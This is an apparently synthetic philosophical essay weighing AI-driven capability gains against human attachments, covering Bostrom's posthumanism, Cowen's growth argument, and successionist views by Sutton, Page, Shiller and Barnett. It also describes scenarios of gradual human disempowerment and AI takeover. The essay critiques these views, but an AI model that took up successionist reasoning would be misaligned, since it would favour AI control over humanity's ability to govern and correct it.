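# Whether general capability gains from advanced AI can outweigh human-centred attachments

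## What is being weighed

Advanced artificial intelligence might greatly expand what people and civilisations can do, for example by curing most diseases, slowing or halting ageing, strengthening human minds and making the economy far more productive. Some of those changes might also take away things people care about, such as a friendship, a craft, or a future in which human beings still run their own affairs. Philosophers debated a version of this trade-off well before recent AI, when they discussed human enhancement, the use of technology to raise capacities that are already healthy. AI broadens the trade-off because, besides changing people, it could do the things they now do for one another or replace them altogether.

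### Capability gains

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names three "general central capacities". Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in body and mind. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. Bostrom does not claim that the list is complete or that its items are sharply separate.

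A posthuman, in his sense, is a being with at least one such capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. A person with an ordinary mind and a thousand years of good health would qualify, but a person with the best memory now alive would not. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes the more extreme changes, draws a similar line. Blackford (2021) reports in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar accepts "moderate" enhancement, to levels within or near the present human range, and rejects "radical" enhancement, to levels that greatly exceed it. Agar's markers for the top of the range include Albert Einstein's intellect and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. The two philosophers therefore agree that better health and memory are good, but disagree about very large improvements.

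Such capacities are general because they serve many different aims. A better memory, for example, helps both a surgeon and a novelist. A capability gain is a large increase in such a capacity, whether in a person or a civilisation. Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, describes how several thousand years of accumulated technology freed much of humanity from illiteracy, periodic starvation and life expectancies of twenty years. He counts institutions such as double-entry accounting and scientific peer review as part of that technology. He suggests productivity growth as a rough measure, but notes that it leaves out fair distribution, ecological diversity and the quality of human relationships.

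### Attachments and partiality

Relationships would be hard to include in such a measure even with complete data. In *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, Kreft (2022) imagines parents who are offered an exchange of their small child, Ada, for another child, Eva. Eva has every quality they value in Ada and some extra ones, such as sleeping better. Ada would flourish with a good family and is too young to notice the change. Kreft argues that if the parents accepted because Eva compares well, we would doubt that they loved Ada.

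Grief follows the same pattern. Someone who loses a copy of a book can usually buy another and stop minding. If Ada died and her parents adopted Eva, nobody would expect their grief to shrink in proportion to the qualities the two girls share. Loving Eva might help them live with the loss, but it would not cancel it. Kreft adds that parents who had accepted the exchange in a moment of confusion would later feel guilty towards Ada, even if they learned that she was better off. Her claim is that loving parents will not treat Ada as replaceable by a child with better qualities, though they may still wish that she slept better and might give her up for her own sake.

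A human-centred attachment is a way of valuing particular people, relationships, practices or humanity itself that does not transfer automatically to something better. Kreft's argument concerns love between persons, so extending it from a child to a practice or a species needs a separate defence. Some philosophers do take that step. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of G. A. Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them, partly because of the existing things' relationships to people.

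Attachment to people usually brings partiality, which means giving some beings more weight because of one's relation to them. Lange's survey, *The Ethics of Partiality*, separates partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. For example, it may be permissible to give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, and it may be obligatory to save your own child first. Lange says most people accept both ideas, though some philosophers reject all partiality as indefensible. His list of relations that might ground special duties runs from children and friends to compatriots and members of one's own species. Whether species membership belongs on that list matters a good deal when the other party is an AI.

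### Three ways to lose something

Arguments about AI and human goods often slide between situations with quite different winners and losers.

**Self-change.** Here people raise their own capacities, perhaps with medicine or brain technology that AI helped to invent. Bostrom illustrates the gains with a story told in the second person. Your knee stops hurting, difficult material begins to make sense, and you feel more warmth towards those you love. By your 170th birthday you play games and make art that no present human could follow. The story also includes a small loss. You used to spend weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and now you discuss more serious things with new ones. Bostrom presents this as part of the improvement, though the old friends might disagree.

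Bostrom separates the claim that it could be good to be posthuman from the claim that it could be good for us to become posthuman. Suppose an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life. It does not follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He might have to lose his memories, aims and personality, in which case he would cease to exist and somebody else would have the better life. Even if he survived, he might have to break a commitment. Bostrom imagines that Bloggs is committed to never acting against his wife's deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him all things considered, even if it improved his health and understanding.

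Bostrom treats this marriage as a special case because he thinks most people with greater capacities could keep their commitments and would complete many of their projects better. Agar is less confident. One of his worries, as Blackford reports it, is that the prospect of an extremely long life might weaken people's attachments to their present loved ones and favoured causes. On either view, the gains at least go to the person who gives something up.

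**Reliance.** People may instead keep the bodies and minds they have while AI takes over roles they used to fill for one another. AI might diagnose patients, teach children, run firms or keep lonely people company. The possible gains are large even for people who never alter themselves. Bostrom imagines superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) bringing cancer therapies without the side effects of chemotherapy and treatments that regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026).

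The losses concern whether people are needed, understand what is happening, and have a say in it. In the newspaper column *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, compares people who receive conclusions from an advanced AI system to pets. A dog may be in excellent health, but nobody explains the vet's prescription to it. Gains and losses can also fall on different people. The patient who recovers is usually not the doctor who lost their work, though one person can gain as a patient and lose as a doctor.

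This outcome could happen without anyone intending it. *The Silent Consensus*, a 2026 lecture text from OpenAI that gives its author's own views and not the company's, describes a hypothetical firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than rival firms that combine people with AI. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to step back. Competition spreads the practice, and people lose their leading role in the economy without having voted on it. They might live very well on the proceeds, provided the machines cared about them, but they might also become less and less able to influence anything.

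In the case of **succession**, AI systems permanently take over humanity's leading role or replace humanity. Some people would welcome this. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes a definition from the news site Vox that describes successionists as regarding AI as "our rightful heir" and being willing to hand over the world even if humans went extinct. They hope for a civilisation of minds more capable, and perhaps morally better, than ours. Humans stand to lose their self-government and possibly their existence, while the gains would go mostly to other beings.

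Torres objects that the label hides a second group, who reject AI heirs but still want posthumans to replace the present species, as long as those posthumans are transformed human beings. Whether this self-change differs from succession in what matters depends on whether the people who begin it are still there when it finishes. Bostrom thinks they could be, especially if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, and preserve memories and many old relationships. An AI system built from scratch could not be considered one of us on the basis of such continuity.

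The line between reliance and succession is also blurry, because a society could hand over one role at a time until humans held no important ones. Crowding out occurs when one option displaces other goods by taking their resources, weakening the practice of them or making them hard to choose. Bostrom himself warned of this sort of danger in 2005, saying that hard-to-quantify assets, including meaningful human relationships, might gradually erode.

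### Two senses of "outweigh"

The claim that a gain outweighs a loss can mean that the result is better in impersonal value, which counts the same whoever has it and whoever is judging. An hour of joy in a stranger's life, or in an AI system's if it can feel joy, adds as much impersonal value as an equal hour in one's own. The claim can also mean that the result is better for the people who must choose, and what is good for them may depend on their own parents, children and plans.

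Even an impartial judge has to decide which group to be impartial toward. On Bernard Gert's analysis, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are impartial toward a group when their actions are not influenced by which members benefit or are harmed. Someone could therefore be perfectly impartial among humans and give AI systems no weight. Successionists need a notion of impersonal value that covers both humans and AI systems.

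In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares how launching superintelligence now and never launching it would affect the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it, and that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an expected 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

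Suppose, for illustration, that the risk today is 50% and that a century of safety research would cut it to 5%. People alive today can expect 700 more years of life from a launch now but only about 40 from waiting, because nearly all of them would die during the century, so launching now is much better for them. In impersonal terms, the future generations who might exist also count, and a delay that raises the odds of their existing from 50% to 95% could be worth far more than the lives it fails to extend. Bostrom leaves that second analysis for later work, though he notes his earlier result that even very long delays can be best impersonally if they reduce the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the exclusive focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish concern for the far future.

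The impersonal standard supports caution in that example but can support the opposite in the succession case. If AI successors would have far better lives than ours, and in far greater numbers, the impersonal sum may favour them even though every human who has to decide stands to lose. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore each appeal to either sense of "outweigh".

"Better for the people who must choose" is itself open to dispute. Bostrom's model could account for lost attachments, because it lets a year of life after the launch have a different quality weight from a year before it. If people lost so much that a later year was worth only half a present one, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 94%. At a tenth of present quality, it would still be 71%. With so many extra years, almost any loss that lowers the value of each year would still leave the acceptable risk high.

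Ada's parents, however, do not mean that years with Eva would score a little lower. A reader commenting on the LessWrong posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar objection, that people want their children to have happy lives and want to live in a world they understand, and that sums of quality-adjusted years do not capture such wishes. One could reply that these wishes should get more weight. The deeper objection is that no weight of this kind is the right tool, and value pluralism is a natural basis for it. Pluralists hold that there are several basic kinds of good, which do not reduce to one another or to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* calls a "super value". Monists believe in a single basic value, so they must ultimately measure love and longevity on the same scale. Pluralists avoid that conclusion, but they have to explain how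 anyone compares such different goods when a choice requires it.

### Why the question is now practical

By late 2026 people who build AI were discussing these trades as plans or expectations. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. The lecture on OpenAI's site describes a similar vision as common in the industry and usually whispered. It is hard to establish how common the vision is, since much of the testimony is anonymous. Others in the field openly reject the idea. The blogger thezvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the AI researcher Jan Leike disavows it and that fellow researcher Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control.

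## The case that capability gains are worth the loss of some attachments

Giving up an attachment for a capability gain is easiest to defend when the same person bears the loss and receives the gain, because nobody then has to justify sacrificing one person's friendship for another person's health. Bostrom's 2008 paper defends gains of this kind at length. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good for the people living them, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and that some people might have nothing to gain.

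### Five levels of objection

Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels:

- Level 0: Creating posthumans is impossible.
- Level 1: The attempt would cost too much, whether in side effects, money or distraction from more important work.
- Level 2: Posthumans would be bad for society, for example because of inequality or conflict with ordinary humans.
- Level 3: Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives.
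- Level 4: Posthuman lives might be as good as ours or better, but it would still be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans.

He replies only to levels 3 and 4. He says feasibility, cost, risk and social consequences matter when deciding what to do, but he sets them aside. He also assumes that his posthumans live in a society that suits them about as well as ours suits us, though he doesn't predict that such a society is the most likely to form.

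These limits affect what Bostrom can show about attachments. If someone loses a friend by becoming posthuman, the loss is theirs and belongs under level 4. A decline in friendship across a whole society, because people were changing at different speeds, would be a level 2 problem, which he does not try to solve. So even if he is entirely right, he has shown only that becoming posthuman could be good for someone in a society where other things have gone well.

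### What people already pay for

Bostrom starts from what people already want, because he thinks denying the value of posthuman capacities would mean rejecting many ordinary beliefs and practices. Health is his clearest example. Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" partly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for an extra $700, they receive $7 million in total for one expected death. A meta-analysis he cites found a median of about $7 million for American workers in their prime. He also cites research suggesting that better health raised American living standards in the twentieth century as much as all other growth in consumption.

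Someone who wants to avoid a fatal accident at 40 may not want to live to 170. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64% said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects, but is not sure, that people treat the plain question as a chance to show that they have come to terms with death, and the question about diet as a practical choice. Neither result shows how many people would want to live for several centuries.

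Bostrom gives more weight to the views of people who are already old. Researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up for excellent health. About 41% would give up none, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The patients' surrogates expected them to give up significantly more. Bostrom sees a similar error in beliefs about paraplegia. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He concludes that people who have reached an age are the best judges of whether life at that age is worth having. But he notes that their judgement would be weaker evidence if an irrational fear of death influenced it.

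The study is also relevant to attachments, although Bostrom does not use it that way. People in their eighties and nineties have usually lost their parents, and many have lost friends or a spouse. Most of these patients still wanted to keep nearly all the time they had left. Life can evidently be worth having after such losses, but that does not mean anyone should choose the losses to get more life.

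### Returns to a better mind

Whether people would want large gains in cognition is a harder question. Almost everyone would accept a better memory, and public spending on education in the United States was 5.7% of GDP in 2003, but each person may want to be only slightly cleverer than they are now. To argue that people would also welcome large gains, Bostrom points to those who already have great ability. In his experience, gifted musicians are more eager to improve than people without a musical ear. Money is different, since an extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper.

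Bostrom argues that, for many cognitive faculties, the more capacity someone already has, the more they benefit from a further improvement. Because gifted musicians might be motivated by fame and fees, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He predicts that the most talented would work at least as hard as the others to develop their abilities. He adds that it would be odd if every improvement were rewarding up to the best human level and none were rewarding beyond it.

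The evidence for this is thin. Bostrom describes his observations of talented people as anecdotal, and the result about the prisoners is his prediction for an imaginary experiment. He also concedes that the causation may be reversed, because people who loved music from the start may have practised more and become good at it. In a footnote he says it would be difficult to determine whether the marginal benefit rises, falls or stays constant at higher levels, which is more cautious than his main text. Extra ability seems to remain worth something across the human range, but if each step is worth less than the one before, an enormous gain would justify a much smaller sacrifice than its size suggests.

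Emotional capacity is hard to define, but it matters a great deal for attachments. People already try to become calmer, less prejudiced and more sensitive to those they trust, and Bostrom counts success in this as a gain in emotional capacity. Such a gain might help someone love their family better. Bostrom also suspects that there are valuable emotions no human brain can yet produce, and compares present humans to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love. If he is right, posthumans might have closer relationships than anyone has now, though not necessarily with the same people.

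### The valley

Another of Bostrom's arguments does not depend on what anyone wants today. He uses "mode of being" for a set of capacities and other general features of a life. A longer life leaves room for more careers and projects, and a stronger mind can have more thoughts and appreciate more kinds of music, so enormously more modes of being are open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with human ones. Bostrom asks why anyone should suppose that all the best ways of living happen to be within reach of human capacities.

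He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage comes down from the mountainside and reports that he saw plains, lakes, forests and the sea from the ridge. Nobody has explored that land, but its size and variety give the tribe some reason to expect great riches there.

If S<sub>P</sub> contained every human way of living, the best life in it would be at least as good as the best human life, because that life would be among the options. The inference is weaker if posthumans cannot live some human lives, which may be the case if part of those lives' value depends on human limits. The size of S<sub>P</sub> also doesn't determine where in it people would end up. A larger space presumably contains more bad lives as well as more good ones, and an irreversible change is riskier than a reversible one. These points do not refute Bostrom, who claims only that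 some posthuman lives would be very good, but they matter to anyone deciding whether or how to become posthuman.

In 2005 Bostrom argued that becoming posthuman need not mean abandoning one's values. He used the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A valley villager who has never seen the sea could value it in this sense. In the same way, posthuman goods might already be among our values, even though we haven't understood them. The theory could also favour staying as we are, since a fully informed villager might still prefer the valley, particularly if his wife would not leave it.

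### Mr and Mrs Bloggs

Bostrom grants that a marriage can decide whether becoming a posthuman would be good for someone, as it does for Mr Bloggs, whose wife does not want him to become one. What is good for Bloggs depends partly on what is important to him. Bostrom says a commitment to oneself, such as a solemn vow never to acquire posthuman capacities, could also be decisive.

Bostrom calls the case special because Mrs Bloggs objects to the change itself, so nothing her husband did afterwards could satisfy her unless she changed her mind. Most commitments are not like that, and some people have none as important to them as this marriage is to Bloggs. For commitments to particular people, as opposed to projects, Bostrom claims only that someone with greater capacities could often still fulfil them.

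The reply works well for promises and less well for friendship. Part of a friendship between equals is that each person can follow what the other thinks and feels. An enhanced person could visit an old friend every week, pay his medical bills and keep every promise to him, and the two might still have lost the kind of conversation that made them friends.

Bostrom's story of the old friends at the pub shows how this could begin. At that stage the enhanced person's abilities are still within the human range, so he could go on talking about football but no longer cares to. By his 170th birthday he uses a language for thoughts that unaugmented people could not have. His old friends, if still alive and unchanged, could no longer understand him even if he wanted them to.

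Bostrom argues that posthumans could keep their interest in human culture, since someone who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. The comparison fits friendship less well. An enhanced person might still enjoy an old friend's company, but the friend, unlike a folk song, might find him baffling or feel humoured.

Friends could avoid this by changing together. In 2005 Bostrom argued that everybody should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman, partly because this would raise the chance that the people you care about could do so too. If two friends both became posthuman, they might understand each other better than before. But each would depend on the other's choice, and someone who preferred to stay as he was could still lose his friend.

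The better defence is that people already accept similar losses. Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults have lost some childhood abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent, and have usually lost touch with many playmates, but few people think they should have stayed children. He argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

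Children, however, usually grow up alongside their friends, and they have not spent thirty years building a marriage. Migration, career change and religious conversion, which Bostrom also mentions, are closer comparisons because adults choose them. Emigrants often leave people they love for a better life. We do not generally think them foolish or heartless, nor do we think it foolish to turn down the same opportunity to stay with loved ones. Bostrom can fairly say that few people have a commitment that rules out every posthuman change, but it is much less clear that few would lose important friendships by changing.

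### Seven conditions for remaining the same person

A gain cannot benefit someone who does not survive it. Bostrom thinks this is little cause for worry when the gain is a longer healthy life. If a scientist were going to switch off your ageing tonight, you might fear that the treatment would fail and kill you, but not that its success would kill you. A condemned prisoner who is pardoned with one day left to live is still the same man, even though the pardon may give him another 40 years and so multiply his life expectancy by 14,610.

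Radical changes to mind and emotion are less clear. Bostrom holds that the case for preserved identity is strongest under seven conditions:

- (a) The changes add new capacities or strengthen old ones, without sacrificing any that the person already has.
- (b) They happen gradually, over an extended period.
- (c) The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- (d) The new capacities do not prevent the person from using the old ones from time to time.
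- (e) The person keeps their old memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) The person keeps many of their old relationships and social connections.
- (g) The transformation fits the person's life story and their conception of themselves.

Under condition (f), a person's relationships are part of the evidence that whoever benefits from the change is the same person who chose it. Someone who lost every old relationship would therefore have a weaker claim to be the person receiving the gains, as well as having given up things they loved.

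But the protection is limited. Condition (f) requires keeping many old relationships, so a person could meet it after losing the one that mattered most. Bostrom adds that identity could be sufficiently preserved even if the seven conditions did not all fully hold, because we should not set a stricter standard for technological change than for migration or conversion. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about ceasing to exist, but it does not help someone who expects to survive and miss their friends.

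### The argument from generality

Bostrom tries not to rely on any particular theory of what makes a life good. He compares the value of posthuman capacities to that of health or money, which normally improve a life, though they may do harm in unusual circumstances. A hedonist and a monk have very different aims, but both do better with sound health and a clear mind. A gain that serves almost every aim should therefore appeal to people who disagree about aims, and they can pursue it together without first settling that disagreement. Bostrom rejects the rival view that a human being can flourish only within a human way of life.

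Attachments are not shared this widely. Ada's parents, for example, have a reason to keep Ada that a stranger does not have. So when a large group makes a decision, a capability gain will often have wider support than any single attachment that conflicts with it.

But a reason that many people share can still be weaker than the reasons on the other side. Ten families might all want a faster road into the city, and want even more to keep the houses that builders would demolish for it. The road would be useful to all of them, whatever they wanted to do in the city, but they would still be right to refuse it.

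### Cowen on growth

The economist Tyler Cowen applies the idea to whole societies in *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay summarising his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). The book's title refers to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights, which he wants societies to hold on to.

Most policies help some people and hurt others, and economists have trouble saying when the overall result is better. For Cowen, the answer is easy when the differences in wealth are large. He thinks virtually everyone is better off in Denmark today than they would have been there in 1930. If much richer societies are better, we have strong reason to choose whatever makes societies much richer.

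Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Cowen says that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, the country would have ended the period with Mexico's standard of living. If a country's growth rate rises by two percentage points, after 55.5 years its income will be three times what it would otherwise have been. If AI added that much to growth and the gain lasted, Cowen's argument would count strongly in favour of AI.

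Cowen also argues that people's well-being is no less important because they will live later. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he says that ordinary financial discounting, applied to a whole society, can make a nickel today worth more than the world's existence hundreds of years from now. Without such discounting, the benefits of growth to future generations are very large compared with most present sacrifices.

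"Wealth" here means more than GDP. Schwarz (2019) quotes the start of the book's definition of "Wealth Plus" as the total value produced over a period. Cowen adjusts this total for leisure, environmental sustainability and other things. He is a pluralist, and he thinks pluralists have stronger reasons than utilitarians to want growth once people are comfortable. He argues that richer societies produce more art and discovery and tend to have kinder workplaces. In Reason's interview *Tyler Cowen*, he says prosperous societies also do well on human caring and civic life.

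A society can do well on caring, though, even while many particular relationships end. Cowen recommends loyalty to family and friends as part of a common-sense morality that, he says, roughly matches what growth requires. That match probably depends on people doing most of the productive work. If AI did it instead, loyalty might contribute much less to growth, and its defenders would need other reasons for it.

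Cowen's one firm limit is rights. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage from Cowen's book in Econlib's *Stubborn Detachments*. The rights are a bare minimum, mainly bans on murder, torture and abuse, and societies may violate them only to prevent something like the end of all value. Cowen makes them nearly absolute because, if people could trade them against other values, the benefits of growth would outweigh them over a long enough period.

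The same reasoning applies to anything the rights do not cover. The rights would stop a government from killing people to speed up growth, but they would not protect a craft, a neighbourhood or a friendship. If compounding growth would eventually outweigh even a right against torture, it would very probably outweigh an unprotected attachment. Someone who finds that result unacceptable has to extend the list of protected things or reject weighing them against growth.

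In an exchange with Cowen, the philosopher Agnes Callard rejects replaceability as a factor in valuing human lives. She reports that his book compares lives to houses: nobody should spend $1 million repairing a house that they could rebuild for $500,000. Cowen claims only that replaceability should count for something, not that replacement cost is the correct measure of a life. Callard answers that one house can replace another but one human being cannot, which is close to Kreft's argument about Ada. Cowen replies that if lives cannot be compared at all, nobody can rank one state of society above another, yet governments have to choose.

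Callard thinks people can choose between things without comparing their value. She decided how much help she owes each of her students without comparing the value of their minds, so she reads their one-page outlines but not their drafts. A society could likewise ask how much protection it owes to people's existing relationships and ways of life before it pursues further growth. Callard admits that working out what one owes is difficult, but her example shows that it can be a reasonable way to decide.

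Other readers doubt that the argument will persuade people who do not already agree. A reviewer in the Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* objects that people would have to agree on what Wealth Plus means, which appears impossible. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Stubborn Attachments*, observes that most people act as if they care little about the distant future. Cowen himself worries most that progress may be temporary.

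His enthusiasm for growth does not extend to changing human beings, either. He said on Conversations with Tyler that most people should be deeply agnostic and somewhat worried about genetic engineering. He also doubted that technology could make life a hundred times better, and expected life to become more like twice as good and quite a bit longer.

### What the gains are for

Memory, health and money are useful because of what people do with them. People who defend general capability gains because they serve many aims usually assume that those aims will stay the same, but a large enough gain may change them too.

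Suppose a woman wants above all to play string quartets with three old friends, and also wants to understand physics. Enhancement makes her a far better cellist and physicist, but it also makes her friends' playing sound so crude that she can no longer bear to join in. Her new abilities would still serve many aims, but not the one she cared about most, and improving her playing further would not help.

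Bostrom would say that she can find harder music and new companions, and that posthumans would create cultural riches of their own. She might well end up with an excellent life. The case for the change would then depend on how good those new pursuits were and whether, for her, they made up for losing the quartet. The usefulness of her abilities for almost anything else would not settle that.

Cowen accepts something similar about pleasure. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer on Conversations with Tyler, suggested that harmless versions of the most enjoyable drugs might make life ten times better, at least in a narrow sense. Cowen answered that for a pluralist such a life might be no better at all, because the other values in it would be weaker. A richer society or a longer life might also be no better if people lost the things they had wanted the money and the years for. A cure for cancer rarely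 raises this problem, since patients who recover can usually go back to the people and work they already cared about, but the problem is much greater for changes that would alter what people care about.

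## The case for AI successors

Successionists would welcome a good enough AI heir to humanity. They ask humans to make a sacrifice that would mostly benefit the AIs, whereas someone who becomes posthuman may lose old friends but would have the better life themselves. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) names the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) among those who suggested the idea of AI succession earlier.

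### The argument and who holds it

Successionists usually reason along these lines:

1. Value is impersonal. A good life adds the same value to the world whoever lives it.
2. AI minds could have more of whatever makes lives valuable than human minds do.
3. Preferring a human future to a better AI future, just because it is human, is therefore a bias.
4. So humanity should welcome a good enough AI successor.

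The people best known for such views do not all defend the whole argument. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, mostly argues that favouring humans is a bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose him, quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, and called it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should live for ever, given that we succeeded earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a New York Times account of an argument between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

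These remarks give little support to the case for AI successors without the claim that AI lives would be better. The fact that humans replaced earlier species does not make every replacement an improvement, and the winner of a competition for resources may have a miserable life or no inner life at all.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. He also wants it to be conscious. An invitation-only symposium in New York discussed the idea in September 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that one speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, instead argued that AI could be "just a tool for us" and help humans flourish.

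The numbered argument compares a human future with an AI one and omits Carson's option. A successionist would reply that AI tools might make people healthy and rich but would not add the better lives that AI minds could have. That reply depends on wanting as much impersonal value as possible, which is a stronger aim than wanting the future to go well.

### Shiller's gradual extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), begins by assuming that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including the capacity for joy, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that they will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made them happy, so we age, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Shiller thinks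 a designer could avoid these defects.

Shiller then argues from a belief most people share, that it would be wrong to keep warming the climate for our own modest benefit when this would harm later generations far more. But climate policy also affects who meets and has children, so many of the people harmed would not have existed without the pollution and could not say they would have been better off without it. Shiller infers that we must be comparing levels of well-being across different possible populations. If we have reason not to choose the lower level, he sees no good ground for denying that we have reason to choose the higher one. This leads to his Future Beneficence Principle, that we ought to make later generations much better off if we can do so at a "comparatively low cost" to ourselves, even when that changes who will exist.

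The principle does not require the future beings to be human. Land, energy and materials are limited, and if artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than ours, Shiller thinks we should engineer our own extinction to make room. He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have artificial descendants for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, not that anyone should be barred from having children or even that we would do wrong by carrying on.

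Shiller's argument depends heavily on the "comparatively low cost" of replacing humans. He considers whether the last humans would be comfortable, and he finds no weighty justification for wanting our species to continue. But people can be hurt when a wish is frustrated, even if the wish has no philosophical justification. A woman who spends forty years keeping a minority language alive loses a great deal if nobody will be left to speak it, even if her old age is pleasant.

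Shiller could answer that the artificial creatures might learn the language. He could also say that the benefits would far outweigh her loss because they would go to every later generation. But the second answer removes the limit that made his principle attractive, because if the future is large enough, any loss to people alive today will be comparatively small.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the usual source for how large the future could be. He estimated how many minds the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support. He assumed about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, with enough energy from each to run 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second. If one human mind needs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, the total is

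10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> minds.

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster's stars would prevent 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives. Even if only biological humans lived there, at ten billion per star, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total of well-being, should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay would lose only a minute fraction of that total, while a catastrophe that ended civilisation would lose all of it. If settlement could last a billion years, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, or 1% of that time.

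Many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, use this reasoning to argue for delaying advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks they misapply it. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the stars. AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity might well settle them, and if the AIs had good lives, most of the astronomical value would still come about. A utilitarian who cares equally about all sentient beings would mourn the people who died but not count the whole future as lost. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species.

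Barnett says human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time, and he does not recommend it or want anyone forcibly replaced. He argues for developing AI quickly because it might cure diseases that will otherwise kill people living now. He estimates that delaying medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to around a billion premature deaths. That looks too high, since about 600 million people die in a decade and AI would not save all of them. He accepts the numbered argument's claims that value is impersonal and that favouring humans as such is a bias, but he does not conclude that anyone should welcome being replaced.

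Barnett's argument requires an AI civilisation to be, on average, at least very nearly as good as a human one, and not just to have a lot of value. Let V be the value of a future under human control and aV the value of a future after an AI takeover. Lowering the chance of a takeover by p is then worth p(1 − a)V. If a is 0, AI is like the asteroid and Bostrom's argument applies in full. If a is 1, the astronomical stake disappears, as Barnett says. But if a is 0.99, the stake is still 1% of V, which on Bostrom's larger estimate means 10<sup>36</sup> lives a century.

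Barnett replies that an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours, and that without evidence we should suspend judgement. But this uncertainty does not make the two civilisations equal in expected value. If an AI civilisation had an even chance of being worth nothing or 1.5 times as much as ours, its expected value would be 0.75 times ours, and preventing a takeover would still matter enormously.

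Some evidence also counts against his diagnosis of bias. The EA Survey asked people in the movement whether most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities. Overall, about 22% agreed and 47% disagreed, but among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. Many of the people most worried about AI therefore expect most future value to come from nonbiological minds, which is hard to explain as favouritism towards humans. They may instead fear that a takeover would produce the wrong minds.

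Critics also explain successionism psychologically. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, thinking about the risks of AI is painful, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well be true of some successionists, but it has no bearing on whether an AI civilisation would be as good as ours.

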